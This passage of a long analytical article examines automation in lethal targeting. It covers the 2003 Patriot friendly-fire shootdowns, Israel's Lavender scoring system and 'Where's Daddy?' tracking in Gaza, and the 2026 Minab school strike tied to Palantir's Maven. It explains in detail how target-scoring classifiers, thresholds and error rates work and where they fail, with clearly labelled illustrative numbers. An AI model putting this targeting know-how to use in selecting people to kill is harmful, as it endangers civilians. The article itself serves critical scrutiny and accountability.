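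The Defense Science Board concluded that Patriot's largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks but was a poor match for this war. It recommended giving operators more control and setting up safe corridors for returning aircraft.

### Why crews monitor automation badly

After the shootdowns, Major General Michael Vane asked the Army's researchers how crews could stay alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley, who led the resulting study, thinks that is unrealistic to expect of anyone. People find it hard to watch closely for long periods when nothing unusual happens. If the system is usually right, they check it less, and they also get less practice at doing the work themselves. When something goes wrong, they must work out what is happening, and by then there may be no time to intervene.

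Hawley argues that an automated system run by a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automatic. On this view, an operator who can veto a launch offers little protection without the knowledge and time to recognise a mistake. He also rejects the assumption that automation reduces the need for training. Operators need to understand how the system's rules work and to practise on difficult cases, but the Army had emphasised routine drills. After the 1991 Gulf War, it had also cut training and used less experienced crews.

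Hawley had warned the Army about these problems in 1992, so he has some stake in being proved right. But the British inquiry and the Defense Science Board also criticised how the Army had trained crews to trust the system. Researchers have since studied this kind of trust in the laboratory too.

Ding doubts that more experienced crews would have made much difference, because the IFF problems left them too little time and information to overrule the software. He puts more weight on the development process, in which the Army and Raytheon, Patriot's main contractor, left testing with operators until it was too late to change the basic design. Hawley also criticises this process. The Patriot crew could probably have avoided hitting the Tornado by waiting, but their training gave them little reason to think that waiting was safe.

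More human control does not always prevent such mistakes. In 1988 the crew of the US warship Vincennes reported that an Iranian airliner was descending and shot it down, killing 290 people. The ship's computer system had correctly shown the plane climbing, though Ding argues that a poor display made the crew's error more likely.

### The case for firing quickly

Patriot crews also engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and none of the nine caused damage or deaths. The Defense Science Board judged eight of the interceptions successful and the ninth probably successful. Crews did not fire at another six Iraqi missiles because of where they were likely to land, according to Arms Control Today's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited*.

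Failing to stop a missile can kill far more people than either of the 2003 mistakes did. In 1991 a timing error in Patriot's software prevented it from intercepting an Iraqi Scud, which killed 28 American soldiers in their barracks in Saudi Arabia. That was a malfunction, but a crew that hesitates too long could also let a missile through. Hawley accepts that people cannot keep up with a large missile attack and that defending against one requires a high level of automation.

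The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado also faced a dilemma, because waiting could have got them killed if the track had been an anti-radiation missile. But the Army and its allies could have reduced the risk to friendly aircraft beforehand by narrowing the criteria, loading the IFF codes and routing aircraft away from the battery. Narrower criteria might have missed an unfamiliar type of missile, but the other two measures would not have made it harder to stop a real attack.

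### What changed afterwards

After the second shootdown, the Air Force stopped Patriot units from firing without its permission, even in self-defence. Hawley notes that an approaching ballistic missile often leaves too little time to get permission. The rule therefore largely ended Patriot's role in the war, though Iraq launched no more missiles that Patriot needed to stop.

The head of the Royal Air Force's Strike Command, who reviewed the inquiry, recommended checking every aircraft's IFF after take-off and adding a cockpit warning for IFF failure to the Tornado. The US Army added checks before launch and taught operators to question the system's classifications. But according to Hawley, as of 2017 the Army had not substantially lengthened their training, and similar incidents still occurred in tests when events did not follow the script.

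Reports by the Pentagon's test office, DOT&E, support that assessment. In fiscal year 2009, DOT&E reported that Patriot had misclassified targets in ground tests and engaged some it should not have. In fiscal year 2016, it said training was still inadequate for complex engagements. The software DOT&E assessed in fiscal year 2018 included changes meant to improve identification and reduce false tracks, but the office found that long-standing training problems continued.

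Patriot still has an automatic mode, but the Army no longer uses it because of past friendly-fire incidents, according to the Congressional Research Service. Friendly fire remains a problem in other air-defence systems. In December 2024 the warship USS Gettysburg shot down one American F/A-18 and narrowly missed another, according to Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets* (2025). Seck's *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that investigators found rushed training and failed equipment had contributed.

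### Who answered for the deaths

Central Command found no negligence by the crew that shot down the Tornado, and nobody faced charges or discipline, according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). At the Oxford inquest, coroner Andrew Walker called the deaths "entirely avoidable". He criticised the decision to put the battery so close to a busy flight path and said its crew was inadequately trained, according to BBC News' *RAF Iraq deaths were 'avoidable'* (2006).

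In the F/A-18 case, an Army board recommended reprimanding the officer who had ordered the launchers to ready, because the officer had not stopped the engagement after launch. Hawley thought this was unfair because the crews had done what the Army had trained them to do. Central Command took more than 20 months to release its findings because its chief had asked for a review, according to a Washington Post report reproduced by the AI Incident Database. Central Command's spokeswoman did not know what the review had concluded. White's father, a former combat pilot, told the Post that he did not hold the soldiers responsible and did not want anyone punished.

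## Lavender: scoring people as targets in Gaza

Lavender is a program that Israeli military intelligence uses to look for members of armed groups in Gaza. Six unnamed intelligence officers say that early in the war the army bombed the homes of people whom Lavender had rated as likely militants. One of the officers says that checking each person before a strike took about 20 seconds. The Israeli military rejects the officers' account and says that Lavender is only a database that analysts consult before identifying targets themselves.

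The officers spoke to the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham, who published their accounts in *‘Lavender’* (2024) through +972 Magazine and its Hebrew partner, Local Call. They said that in earlier wars the army had bombed only senior commanders in their homes, and intelligence staff had investigated each one. After 7 October 2023, when Hamas-led militants killed about 1,200 people in Israel and abducted 240, the army made every member of Hamas's military wing a target, regardless of rank. The list of targets grew from a few dozen names to tens of thousands, and the army did not know who many of the junior members were.

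Gaza's health authorities say the war has killed more than 73,000 Palestinians (Balmer, 2026, *Israeli whistleblowers detail Gaza civilian toll in Venice film*). Nobody has published how many of them died in strikes on people Lavender had flagged.

### Allegations, denials and confirmed facts

In an online statement last updated in October 2026, the Israel Defense Forces (IDF, 2024) says it is "completely false" that its systems select targets autonomously or that it uses them in ways that break international law. According to Wood and colleagues, Israel has also likened Lavender to a glorified Excel sheet.

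The first denial only partly addresses the officers' allegation, which was that people approved strikes after a token check, not that software attacked on its own. Human Rights Watch analysed four of the army's digital tools and also says they are not autonomous weapons, because a person decides separately whether to attack. The dispute is over what people did before they approved a target.

Public remarks by an Israeli officer undermine the description of Lavender as a mere database. In 2023 a colonel who led the artificial intelligence centre of Unit 8200, the army's signals intelligence unit, told a conference about a system that finds "dangerous people" from a list of people the army had already incriminated. Israel Defense's *IDF used artificial intelligence to expose Hamas commanders, says top IDF commander* reports that the system did in seconds what had once taken hundreds of investigators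 weeks. The colonel did not name the system, but Human Rights Watch believes it was either Lavender or another tool built on the same technology.

| | The officers' account | The military's account | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| What Lavender is | Software that rates almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 | A database that cross-references existing intelligence | The colonel described scoring software of this kind |
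| How a junior militant became a target | Lavender flagged the person, and an officer checked that he was a man | An analyst examined the intelligence and an authorised officer approved the target | The army has not published records of individual decisions |
| "Where's Daddy?" | Software alerted officers when a target came home | The statement does not discuss it | Human Rights Watch confirmed that the army uses a tool with this function |
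| Expected civilian deaths | Commanders set a fixed allowance for each junior militant | Staff assessed every strike individually | The army has not published its assessments |

The officers are anonymous, which makes their accounts hard to check, and they disagree on some details. But several of them described their own part in the killing, so they had little reason to exaggerate it.

*'NAZA'* (Abraham and Szor, 2026) describes a later documentary based on interviews with 24 soldiers, most of them intelligence officers. The title is the army's Hebrew acronym for collateral damage. The interviews are not wholly independent of the 2024 investigation, since the directors had already published some of the testimony in earlier reports. The military did not immediately respond to Reuters' questions about the film, according to The Jerusalem Post's *'NAZA' documentary premieres in Venice with Gaza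 war claims*. The military's updated statement, released a month later, still denies the main allegations.

### What goes into a score

Israel controls or can intercept much of Gaza's communications. In the interview *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026), the computer scientist Rainer Rehak lists phone locations, call records, payments, video surveillance, drone images and family ties among the available data. The officers said the software uses information about most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents.

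Yossi Sariel, a former head of Unit 8200, described a similar "target machine" in a 2021 book. His examples of suspicious features include being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months and moving house often. People choose the first features, and the software later finds others. It is not known whether Lavender uses these features. If it does, the war will have made some of them much less useful. After the army ordered more than a million people to leave northern Gaza on 13 October 2023, a change of address was weak evidence that someone was a militant.

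### Learning from known militants and everyone else

Developers usually train a classifier on examples of both groups, such as emails marked as spam or genuine. An army looking for militants has a list of people it believes are militants, but no comparable list of confirmed civilians. Positive-unlabelled learning works without the second list. The program learns what separates the listed people from the rest of the population, then looks for unlisted people who resemble the listed ones. Human Rights Watch found this method in the colonel's presentation, and Rehak says Lavender uses it.

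Suppose that 20,000 militants live in a territory and the army has listed 4,000 of them, or one in five. The program finds a pattern of calls and journeys, and 10% of the people who share it are on the list. If the list is a random fifth of all militants, there should be five militants with that pattern for every one on the list. About 50% of the people who share the pattern are therefore militants. In general,

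chance of being a militant = chance of being on the list ÷ share of militants on the list.

Each part of this calculation can go wrong. The army does not know how many militants there are, so it has to guess what share of them is on its list. If the list in the example contained two fifths of them, the chance would be 25% instead of 50%. The listed militants may also be unrepresentative, because senior commanders are easier to identify than junior fighters and may use their phones differently. Human Rights Watch says the method depends heavily on "unsubstantiated guesswork" when most of the people in the data are unconfirmed.

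A program can still rank people without knowing the share, because dividing every result by the same number leaves the order unchanged. But then a rating of 80, like a face-matching score of 0.8, would show only resemblance, not an 80% chance of being right.

The list may have contained the wrong people. A source who worked with the team that trained Lavender told Abraham that the training data included employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry and civil defence workers, whom he did not consider militants. A civil defence worker makes calls and journeys much like those of other civilians with similar jobs. A program that learns to treat such behaviour as a sign of militancy will flag more civilians, even if its calculations are correct.

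### A threshold that moved with the demand for targets

The army then chose the threshold for treating a person as a potential target. In his lecture, the colonel said officers "rank the results and determine the threshold". B., a senior officer who used Lavender, told Abraham that the threshold changed often. He said that on days with too few targets, the army attacked people with lower ratings, and that superiors were shouting for more targets.

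According to B., Lavender marked 37,000 people at its peak. The number depended on how broadly the army defined a Hamas operative, so it was not a count of known militants. When the army used a broader definition, the software began to flag police officers and civil defence staff. B. said these people helped Hamas govern but did not really endanger soldiers.

People added by lowering the threshold are usually more likely to be wrongly flagged, because they resemble known militants less. Suppose 20,000 people score above the first threshold and 10% of them are wrongly flagged, and the army then lowers the threshold and adds 17,000 people, 30% of whom are wrongly flagged.

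| | People flagged | Wrongly flagged | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above the first threshold | 20,000 | 2,000 | 10% |
| Added by the lower threshold | 17,000 | 5,100 | 30% |
| Total | 37,000 | 7,100 | 19% |

An accuracy check made at the first threshold would greatly understate the errors on the longer list. The 30% figure is invented, and it is unclear which threshold the army was using when it checked Lavender's accuracy.

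### What the 10% error rate measured

The officers said that the army used Lavender only as an aid for about the first two weeks of the war. Intelligence staff then manually checked a random sample of several hundred people Lavender had selected and found that it had correctly identified their affiliation with Hamas in 90% of cases. Based on this result, the army allowed officers to adopt Lavender's lists without examining the underlying intelligence.

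The staff checked only people whom the software had flagged, so the 10% is a false discovery rate, the share of flags that were wrong. At that rate, the longest list would include 3,700 people flagged by mistake. This is not a count of deaths, because the army did not attack everyone on the list.

The false positive rate would be far lower. If about 2.26 million of Gaza's residents were not militants, 3,700 false positives would be 0.16% of them. A defender of Lavender could have described the same performance as fewer than two errors per thousand civilians. SKYNET could not have reached a 10% false discovery rate at its reported accuracy, because al-Qaeda's couriers were much rarer in Pakistan than Hamas members are in Gaza.

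A sample of several hundred leaves some uncertainty, though the choice of what to check matters more. If staff checked 300 people and found 30 errors, the true error rate could plausibly lie between about 7% and 14%, or roughly 2,600 to 5,200 people on a list of 37,000.

Staff reportedly checked the sample for affiliation with Hamas, which also governs Gaza and employs police officers, clerks and rescue workers. The military's own rules allow attacks on members of an organised armed group, such as Hamas's military wing, and on people who take a direct part in hostilities. A clerk in a Hamas-run ministry is affiliated with Hamas but fits neither description. If the staff counted such people as correct, more than 10% of those flagged were people whom the army could not lawfully attack. B., however, described the error as the share who did not belong to the military wing at all. The two definitions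 imply different numbers of wrongly flagged civilians, and the public cannot tell which one the staff applied.

Even a precise definition would leave hard cases. One source asked whether someone who had left Hamas, or who helped it without pay, counted as an operative. +972 Magazine's *Why human agency is still central to Israel’s AI-powered warfare* notes that Lavender misidentified about a tenth of its targets "even by its own lax criteria".

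### When a militant gives away his phone

Lavender could also correctly identify a militant and still lead the army to the wrong man, because the software links a person to a phone number and the army follows the phone. If a militant gives his phone away, its records still show his years of contact with other militants, but someone else is carrying it. B. said that militants often passed phones to a son, an older brother or "just a random man", whom the army then bombed at home with his family. He said this caused most of Lavender's mistakes.

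A check of affiliation can miss this error, because an analyst who looks up the phone's registered owner finds a real Hamas member and marks the result as correct. Suppose the software is right about affiliation in 90% of cases, and 10% of the phones have since changed hands. The army would then find the right man only 81% of the time (0.9 × 0.9). A check made in October would also miss phones that changed hands in November. Another source told Abraham that Palestinians change phones constantly during war, because they lose them or give them to a friend or a wife.

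The officers' main remaining check would seldom have caught the mistake either. They said they only had to confirm that the target was male, because Hamas's military wing has no women. B. did this by listening to the person's voice. This would catch the error if a militant had given his phone to his wife, but not if he had given it to his brother. The check also did not protect all children. One source said Lavender had marked some minors, because operatives were usually over 17 but the system did not require it.

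### Twenty seconds each

B. said he spent about 20 seconds on each person and handled dozens a day. At 20 seconds each, one officer could review 37,000 people in about 206 hours, or 26 eight-hour days. At an hour each, the review would take 37,000 hours.

The 206-hour figure is only an illustration. The 20-second figure comes from one officer, B., describing his own routine, and it covers only the decision that a person was a suitable target. B. said that permission to bomb also depended on a review of the expected civilian deaths. He still thought he had added nothing but "a stamp of approval" to the decision about the target.

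The officers said the army had relaxed its checks because Lavender was usually right. Automation bias often arises for this reason, but here the army had reportedly made the reduced checking its policy. One source said the army treated mistakes "statistically", so an officer could go ahead without knowing whether the software was right about a particular man. If this account is accurate, the army accepted the error rate as part of the specification, and wrong flags were an expected result of using Lavender.

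### Tracking people to their homes

To find the people Lavender flagged, the army used surveillance systems that the officers said linked each person to a family home and tracked thousands of people at once. One of the tracking programs, called "Where's Daddy?", alerted an officer when a flagged man came home, and the officer then marked the house for bombing. The army preferred homes because people were easiest to find there.

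At first, officers entered several thousand names into the tracking programs, including members of Hamas's elite force and anyone who had entered Israel on 7 October. Later, one source said, they entered everyone on Lavender's list. Another source added about 1,200 names in one day on his own initiative, because the number of attacks had fallen.

Phone location is a poor guide to who is inside a house. Human Rights Watch says that cell tower and GPS data are not accurate enough for a precise attack, and that the owner may not be carrying the phone. The Jerusalem Post reports that, according to officers in *NAZA*, the words "daddy's home" on a child's phone were enough to trigger a strike. Sometimes the targeted man was not there when the bomb fell. Abraham and Szor say this happened in many cases, and Abraham attributes it to officers who did not verify the man's location in real time.

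The Gospel, or Habsora in Hebrew, is a separate system that suggests buildings to attack. The Israeli military says an analyst must examine each suggestion independently. Human Rights Watch, relying on press reports, says the system's suggestions included the family homes of suspected militants and "power targets", large civilian buildings that the army attacked partly to shock the population. By mid-December 2023, Israeli forces had struck more than 22,000 targets in Gaza, according to OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023), and the military said it used AI to select many of them.

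### How many civilians the army would accept killing

Two officers said that in the first weeks of the war, commanders set a limit on how many civilians a strike on a junior militant could kill. One officer put the limit at 15 and the other at 20. In earlier wars, the army had allowed no civilian deaths in strikes on targets of that rank. For a strike on a senior commander in this war, it sometimes allowed more than 100.

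According to B., the limit for junior militants dropped from 15 to five after about a week. The lower limit made attacks difficult because the army could not bomb a house if the whole family was home. Commanders then raised it again. British police chiefs made a similar choice when they dropped a stricter face-matching threshold because it produced fewer leads.

Three officers said the army used only unguided bombs against the junior militants whom Lavender had flagged, to save expensive precision weapons for more important targets. This choice added to the deaths because an unguided bomb usually destroyed the whole house.

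A limit on civilian deaths also protects people only if the army can count the civilians at risk. Abraham reports that automated software miscalculated how many civilians were in each house. In May 2024 Human Rights Watch found what appeared to be operational data in the source code of the army's evacuation website. The data included population figures for 620 blocks of Gaza that matched a ten-year-old census. Human Rights Watch could not confirm where the data came from or how the army used it. The army also estimated how many people had left an area by tracking phones, although many residents had no electricity to charge them.

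Suppose a house normally holds ten people and only 20% of the phones in the neighbourhood are still active. A program that counts every inactive phone as a resident who has left would estimate that two people remain in the house. If half of those who stayed have a dead battery, the real average is four. With a limit of three civilian deaths, officers could approve the strike and kill more civilians than their rule allowed.

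### Deaths from wrong and right identifications

If the army attacks a misidentified man at home, it kills him and whoever lives with him. Attacking a correctly identified militant at home can also kill many civilians. Suppose the army carries out 1,000 strikes on homes, each killing the targeted man and five civilians, and 10% of the identifications are wrong.

| | Strikes | Men targeted and killed | Others killed |
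|---|---|---|---|
| Identification correct | 900 | 900 militants | 4,500 civilians |
| Identification wrong | 100 | 100 civilians | 500 civilians |

The strikes kill 5,100 civilians. Of these, 600 die because of a wrong identification, and 4,500 die in strikes on men whom the army identified correctly. If *e* is the share of wrong identifications and *k* the number of other people in each house, then

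share of civilian deaths due to misidentification = *e*(1 + *k*) ÷ (*e* + *k*).

This is about 12% with *e* at 10% and *k* at five, and about 11% with 15 other people in each house. If Lavender had made no errors and the army had called off those strikes, the 600 would have survived, but the other 4,500 would still have died. Their deaths depended on the decision to bomb homes, the choice of weapon and the number of civilian deaths commanders would accept. When a correctly identified militant was out, the strike still killed his family.

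The real numbers are unknown, but families died together. According to UN figures quoted by Abraham, 6,120 of the people killed in the first month, more than half of the total, belonged to 1,340 families. That is an average of between four and five deaths per family. The figures do not separate strikes on people Lavender had flagged from other attacks.

Abraham blames Lavender's decisions for thousands of deaths, mostly of women, children or others who were not fighting. The officers' testimony gives at least as much reason to blame the people who set the rules. One officer, A., saw no legal problem with killing a Hamas soldier in itself, but he was troubled by the permission to kill so many civilians along with one soldier.

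### Whether human approval was a real safeguard

The military's strongest answer is that its procedures forbid what the officers describe. They require an analyst to identify each target, another intelligence officer to approve it, and an operational commander to decide whether to strike. Analysts may not identify someone as a target solely because that person appears in Lavender. Staff must weigh the expected civilian harm of each attack separately.

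Even if those rules existed, officers could have ignored them or their superiors could have relaxed them. The IDF's statement mostly describes what the procedures require, whereas the officers described what they did in the autumn of 2023. The rules also matter to the legal argument, because a commander who broke them would have a weaker defence than one who followed them.

The military could use its own records to test the officers' claim that approval was a formality. If Lavender was wrong about 10% of the people it flagged, analysts who examined each case properly should have rejected roughly one in ten. A rejection rate close to zero would support the officers' claim. The military has not published its rejection rate or how long analysts spent on each person.

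### Whether people would have chosen worse targets

The military says its tools make intelligence analysis more precise and less prone to error. Perry World House's *Designing Lawful Military AI* describes this as a common argument for such systems, but finds it hard to reconcile with reports from Gaza. B. made a similar argument from personal experience. He and everyone around him had lost people on 7 October, and he trusted a statistical method more than "a soldier who lost a friend two days ago".

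He may be right that angry, exhausted officers would have made more mistakes per target, though no published figures compare Lavender's error rate with that of analysts who worked without it. But Lavender also increased the number of people the army could target. If analysts had picked 50 commanders by hand and been wrong about 20% of them, they would have marked ten people by mistake, whereas a 10% error rate on a list of 37,000 people means 3,700 mistakes.

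Ben Daniel (2026) argues in *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible* that this increase in scale was the main harm. The army said it had attacked 15,000 targets in the first 35 days, more than twice as many as in the whole 51-day war of 2014. Ben Daniel argues that Israel could not have killed so many people without such tools.

However, it is uncertain how many fewer people would have died if the army had never built Lavender. Ben Daniel quotes an exchange from the Israeli press in which the chief of staff told Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu, about two days into the war, that the army did not have 5,000 approved targets. Netanyahu reportedly replied that he didn't care about targets and told him to "bring down buildings". A government with that attitude might have bombed heavily without Lavender, and with even less information about who was inside. One officer told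 Abraham that he found the junior militants "more ethical" targets than the high-rises the army destroyed for deterrence. Still, Lavender plainly made it easier to present each strike on a house as an attack on a particular militant.

### Whether the war left no time to check

*On the AI-Driven Targeting System in Gaza* (Neustein, 2026) calls Lavender an inevitable part of this war. The military argues that it needs Lavender because Hamas has tens of thousands of militants and hides them and its weapons among civilians, so analysts have to sort enormous amounts of intelligence. The officers partly agreed, saying Hamas had built tunnels under hospitals and schools and placed military assets near civilian buildings. One argued that an army at war has no time to investigate every junior militant and must accept some mistakes.

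This is a good reason to use software to decide whom analysts should investigate first, but a weaker reason to let them skip the investigation. A hundred analysts working ten hours a day could have spent an hour on each of the 37,000 people in 37 days. An hour might not be enough, and the analysts had other work, but the army could have started with the highest ratings and left the rest for later. It apparently had no shortage of targets either. C., another officer, said that when they called off one attack they moved to the next, because "you have another 36,000 waiting".

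Several officers said the army routinely bombed suspected militants in family homes where no military activity was taking place, so the presence of Hamas among civilians does not explain these strikes either. The laws of war allow an army to attack a fighter at home, as Human Rights Watch acknowledges, but the expected civilian harm must not be excessive compared with the military advantage. That advantage was often small for a junior militant. The officers said the army would not use an expensive bomb on one, and one officer called these people "garbage targets".

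## The Minab school strike and the Maven targeting system

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, American missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a city in southern Iran, killing more than 150 people, most of them children. Outdated targeting records led the US military to the building, which was still listed as a military site years after it had become a school. Outdated information could cause a similar error in Gaza, where the Israeli army could track a militant's phone to someone else who was now carrying it.

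The military prepared its strikes with the Maven Smart System, a program from the American company Palantir that combines intelligence and helps staff choose targets. Former officials at first blamed the mistake only on people. Later press reports about an unpublished Pentagon inquiry also cite over-reliance on AI.

### The strike and the question of who fired

The school had just announced that it was closing because of the war, and teachers were waiting for parents to collect the children. Many parents later said they had half an hour or less between the announcement and the strike. Airwars (2026), a group that records civilian deaths in war, quotes a Red Crescent doctor who said the principal and a teacher moved pupils to the prayer room after the first missile hit. A second missile then hit that area, and only a few of the people sheltering there survived.

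On 7 March President Trump said, without giving evidence, that the strike was "done by Iran". The next day the investigative group Bellingcat said it had authenticated a video of a Tomahawk missile hitting the area next to the school. According to ProPublica, the United States is the only country in the war known to have Tomahawks. Two American officials told The Intercept that by 11 March a preliminary military inquiry had found the United States responsible (*Pentagon Report*, 2026). Another official told the Associated Press (2026) that the military had evidence almost immediately that the site of the school had been hit.

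The US government has still not directly accepted blame. In May Admiral Brad Cooper, whose US Central Command ran the American campaign, conceded that the strike "correlated" with an American missile (Shalev, 2026, *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran*). Investigators gave Central Command their findings in April. An official quoted by Egypt Independent attributed the delay since then to the need to further examine failures that went back years. The findings were still unpublished in late October, so most of what is known about them comes from unnamed officials.

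A UN fact-finding mission reported in September that it had "reasonable grounds" to believe the United States had committed a war crime by launching an indiscriminate attack. It concluded that the school building was the intended point of impact. According to the Associated Press' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*, this rules out a stray missile or damage from an attack on the Revolutionary Guard compound next door. The missiles apparently hit the building the military aimed at, but the military had misidentified it. The White House responded by accusing the UN Human Rights Council, which had set up the mission, of "spouting unserious nonsense for decades". Rona (2026), in *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission's Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran*, argues that the mission could have made a more convincing case. Whether such a mistake can be a crime depends on what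 the people involved knew and what they should have checked.

### How many people died

Airwars has identified 157 of the dead by name, including 123 children, all aged 13 or younger. In April, Minab's prosecutor announced a total of 156: 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a pharmacy technician and a six-month-old foetus.

EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) attributes the figure of 157 deaths to the UN mission, but the mission's own count seems to be slightly lower. The mission found that two American strikes that day killed at least 178 people, 22 of them in the town of Lamerd, which leaves at least 156 in Minab. YAC News' *UN investigators conclude the US committed war crimes* (2026) also gives the mission's toll as at least 156. A UN News article republished by Global Issues as *UN fact-finding mission on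 Iran focuses on plight of civilians* (2026) reports more than 150 dead, about 120 of them children.

Early reports gave higher death tolls. In March The Intercept reported at least 175 deaths, and OPB's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026) reported at least 165. Iranian state media gave a figure of 168. The Associated Press reports this as the total, while Egypt Independent reports it as the number of children killed, along with 14 adults. The prosecutor's investigation revised the total from 168 to 156, but five UN human rights experts still gave a figure of at least 168 in a July letter published by the UN human rights office (OHCHR, 2026).

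### How the school stayed on the target list

The school stood on land that was once part of the Revolutionary Guard compound. By 2017 new walls and separate entrances appear to have cut it off from the base. A satellite image from 2018 showed brightly painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings. The New York Times' *US at fault in strike on Shajarah Tayyebeh school in Iran* also reports that watchtowers near the building had disappeared and that the school had three public entrances.

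An American analyst noticed the changes in 2019 and recorded them in a digital intelligence tool. But the tool had no link to the official database from which the military develops targets, so the note never reached commanders. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a Los Angeles Times investigation, reports that at least two intelligence databases have never had such a link. The central database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual data entry. Its automated replacement, MARS, is years behind schedule. In 2020, Congress's audit office pointed out long-standing deficiencies.

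Staff reviewed the Minab building several times, but nobody updated its entry. Such reviews can make an old record look more reliable than it is. If a reviewer confirms an entry without looking at new evidence, the entry gets a recent review date, but its information is no newer.

The imagery was seven years old, according to New York Times reporting cited by The Decoder. Pictures that old would date from about 2019, and the playground was already visible in 2018. If both reports are right, the pictures should have shown a school, so their age alone does not explain the mistake. Perhaps reviewers did not look at them closely, or saw a few walls and painted surfaces and had no earlier picture to compare them with.

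The Defense Intelligence Agency, which runs the database, supplied the "target coding" for the strike. People briefed on the inquiry's preliminary findings told The New York Times that the coding labelled the school building as a military target when it reached Central Command.

### The checks that could have caught it

American targeting procedure includes an optional step called target vetting, in which staff check whether the intelligence about a target is accurate. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that it would be unthinkable for a commander to skip this step on the first day of a new campaign. Central Command reviewed targets before the war, but it is unclear whether anyone started the vetting.

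Albergotti (2026) of Semafor writes in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* that staff would normally also have reviewed the targets in the 24 to 48 hours before the strike. If they saw anything odd, they could ask for image-analysis software to compare satellite pictures from different dates. This software is good at finding new walls and a playground, but under this procedure staff used it only after a person had noticed something suspicious.

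Three sources told CNN that the Pentagon's platform for developing targets gave staff repeated alerts to re-verify outdated intelligence, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*. The sources said that people ignored the alerts for the sake of "expediency" and that this directly contributed to the strike.

Under Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, the Pentagon had also cut roughly 90% of the staff whose job was to prevent civilian deaths, leaving fewer than 20 such staff across the department. Central Command's team shrank from ten people to one, and no civilian-harm official reviewed the Minab site before the strike. These findings come from a September 2026 Bloomberg investigation, summarised in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026).

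American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. At an hour per target, one person would have needed 125 eight-hour days to review 1,000 of them, and ten people would have needed twelve and a half. Even the original team could not have reviewed every target at short notice, but it could have started with buildings close to homes and shops.

### How old records produce wrong targets

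Buildings change use slowly, so a target list can be almost entirely correct when staff compile it and still become dangerous later. If a share *r* of the listed sites changes use each year, and nobody updates the list for *n* years, then

share of the list that is out of date = 1 − (1 − *r*)^*n*.

Suppose that one site in 200 changes use each year, a rate invented for illustration, and that the military attacks 1,000 sites from the list.

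| Years since anyone checked | Share out of date | Wrong sites among 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | 5 |
| 7 | 3.4% | 34 |
| 20 | 9.5% | 95 |

The last row is plausible. In the mid-2010s some of the American target data on Syria was 10 or 20 years old, according to The Decoder. Most wrong sites would not be occupied schools, since many former military buildings stand empty or become warehouses. But the number of wrong sites hit grows with the number of attacks, and a military that can plan 1,000 strikes in a day will reach entries in its target data that a slower one would not have used.

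A targeting program can read such an entry's "military" label correctly, rank the site by the commander's priorities and propose a suitable missile, all without malfunctioning. More accurate missiles would not prevent the mistake, because they would still hit the building on the list.

The mistake does not require AI either. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. George Tenet, then head of the CIA, told Congress that officers had picked the wrong building and that the databases they used to check it did not show the embassy at its current address.

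### What Maven does

The Pentagon began Project Maven to analyse drone video with software. Google worked on it until 2018, when it withdrew after protests over its involvement, and Palantir stepped in. The present system does several jobs that staff once did in separate programs:

- It combines information from drones, satellites, radar and written reports in a single display.
- It detects objects such as vehicles in images and video, using models that developers trained on large amounts of military footage.
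- It suggests possible targets and helps staff rank them.
- It helps match weapons to targets, taking account of things like fuel and available munitions.

Albergotti writes that staff can plan a strike by clicking and dragging, and that this turns hours or days of work into minutes.

Most of Maven's functions are narrow. An object detector finds vehicles, for example, and another program only matches missiles to buildings. But Maven also contains Anthropic's Claude, a large language model that can do many kinds of tasks, so Maven is not entirely narrow.

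Accounts differ on what the language model did in Iran. Albergotti says it scanned and summarised documents, and wrote in March that such models were far from capable of making targeting decisions. The Decoder, citing earlier reports, says Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. No public account shows that the model read the school's record or recommended striking it. The database error did not depend on a language model, since an ordinary sorting program would have passed on the same wrong label.

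### Maven's record before Iran

In the best-known published comparison, reported by Bloomberg in 2024, soldiers of the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps identified a tank correctly 84% of the time, while Maven's object detection was right about 60% of the time, and less than 30% in snow. The software has probably improved since then. The figures also have little bearing on Minab, because the school was a fixed building already on a list, and nobody needed software to detect it.

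A 2019 attack in Syria shows how a correct detection can contribute to civilian deaths. American special forces were raiding the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, near the village of Barisha. About 300 metres away, three farm workers were driving home from an olive press. Most American surveillance was trained on the compound. The people watching had missed the vehicle, but Maven detected it. The ground commander then called in an attack. It killed Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo, and the third man, Barakat, lost his right arm.

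Shabibi (2026) reports this story in *Maven's dawn*, an investigation for Airwars and The Intercept. It draws on the journalist Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*, which first revealed the software's role. The software correctly detected a vehicle, but it could not determine who was inside or why they were there, and a vehicle near a raid is a poor proxy for a threat. This detection would have counted as a success in a test of how well Maven finds vehicles.

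The commander still had to decide what the vehicle was doing, so Maven was only one cause of the attack. But if the software had missed the vehicle, as the people watching did, the men would probably have got home. The military rejected Barakat's claim. After an investigation by the broadcaster NPR, the Pentagon opened a second review but never released the results.

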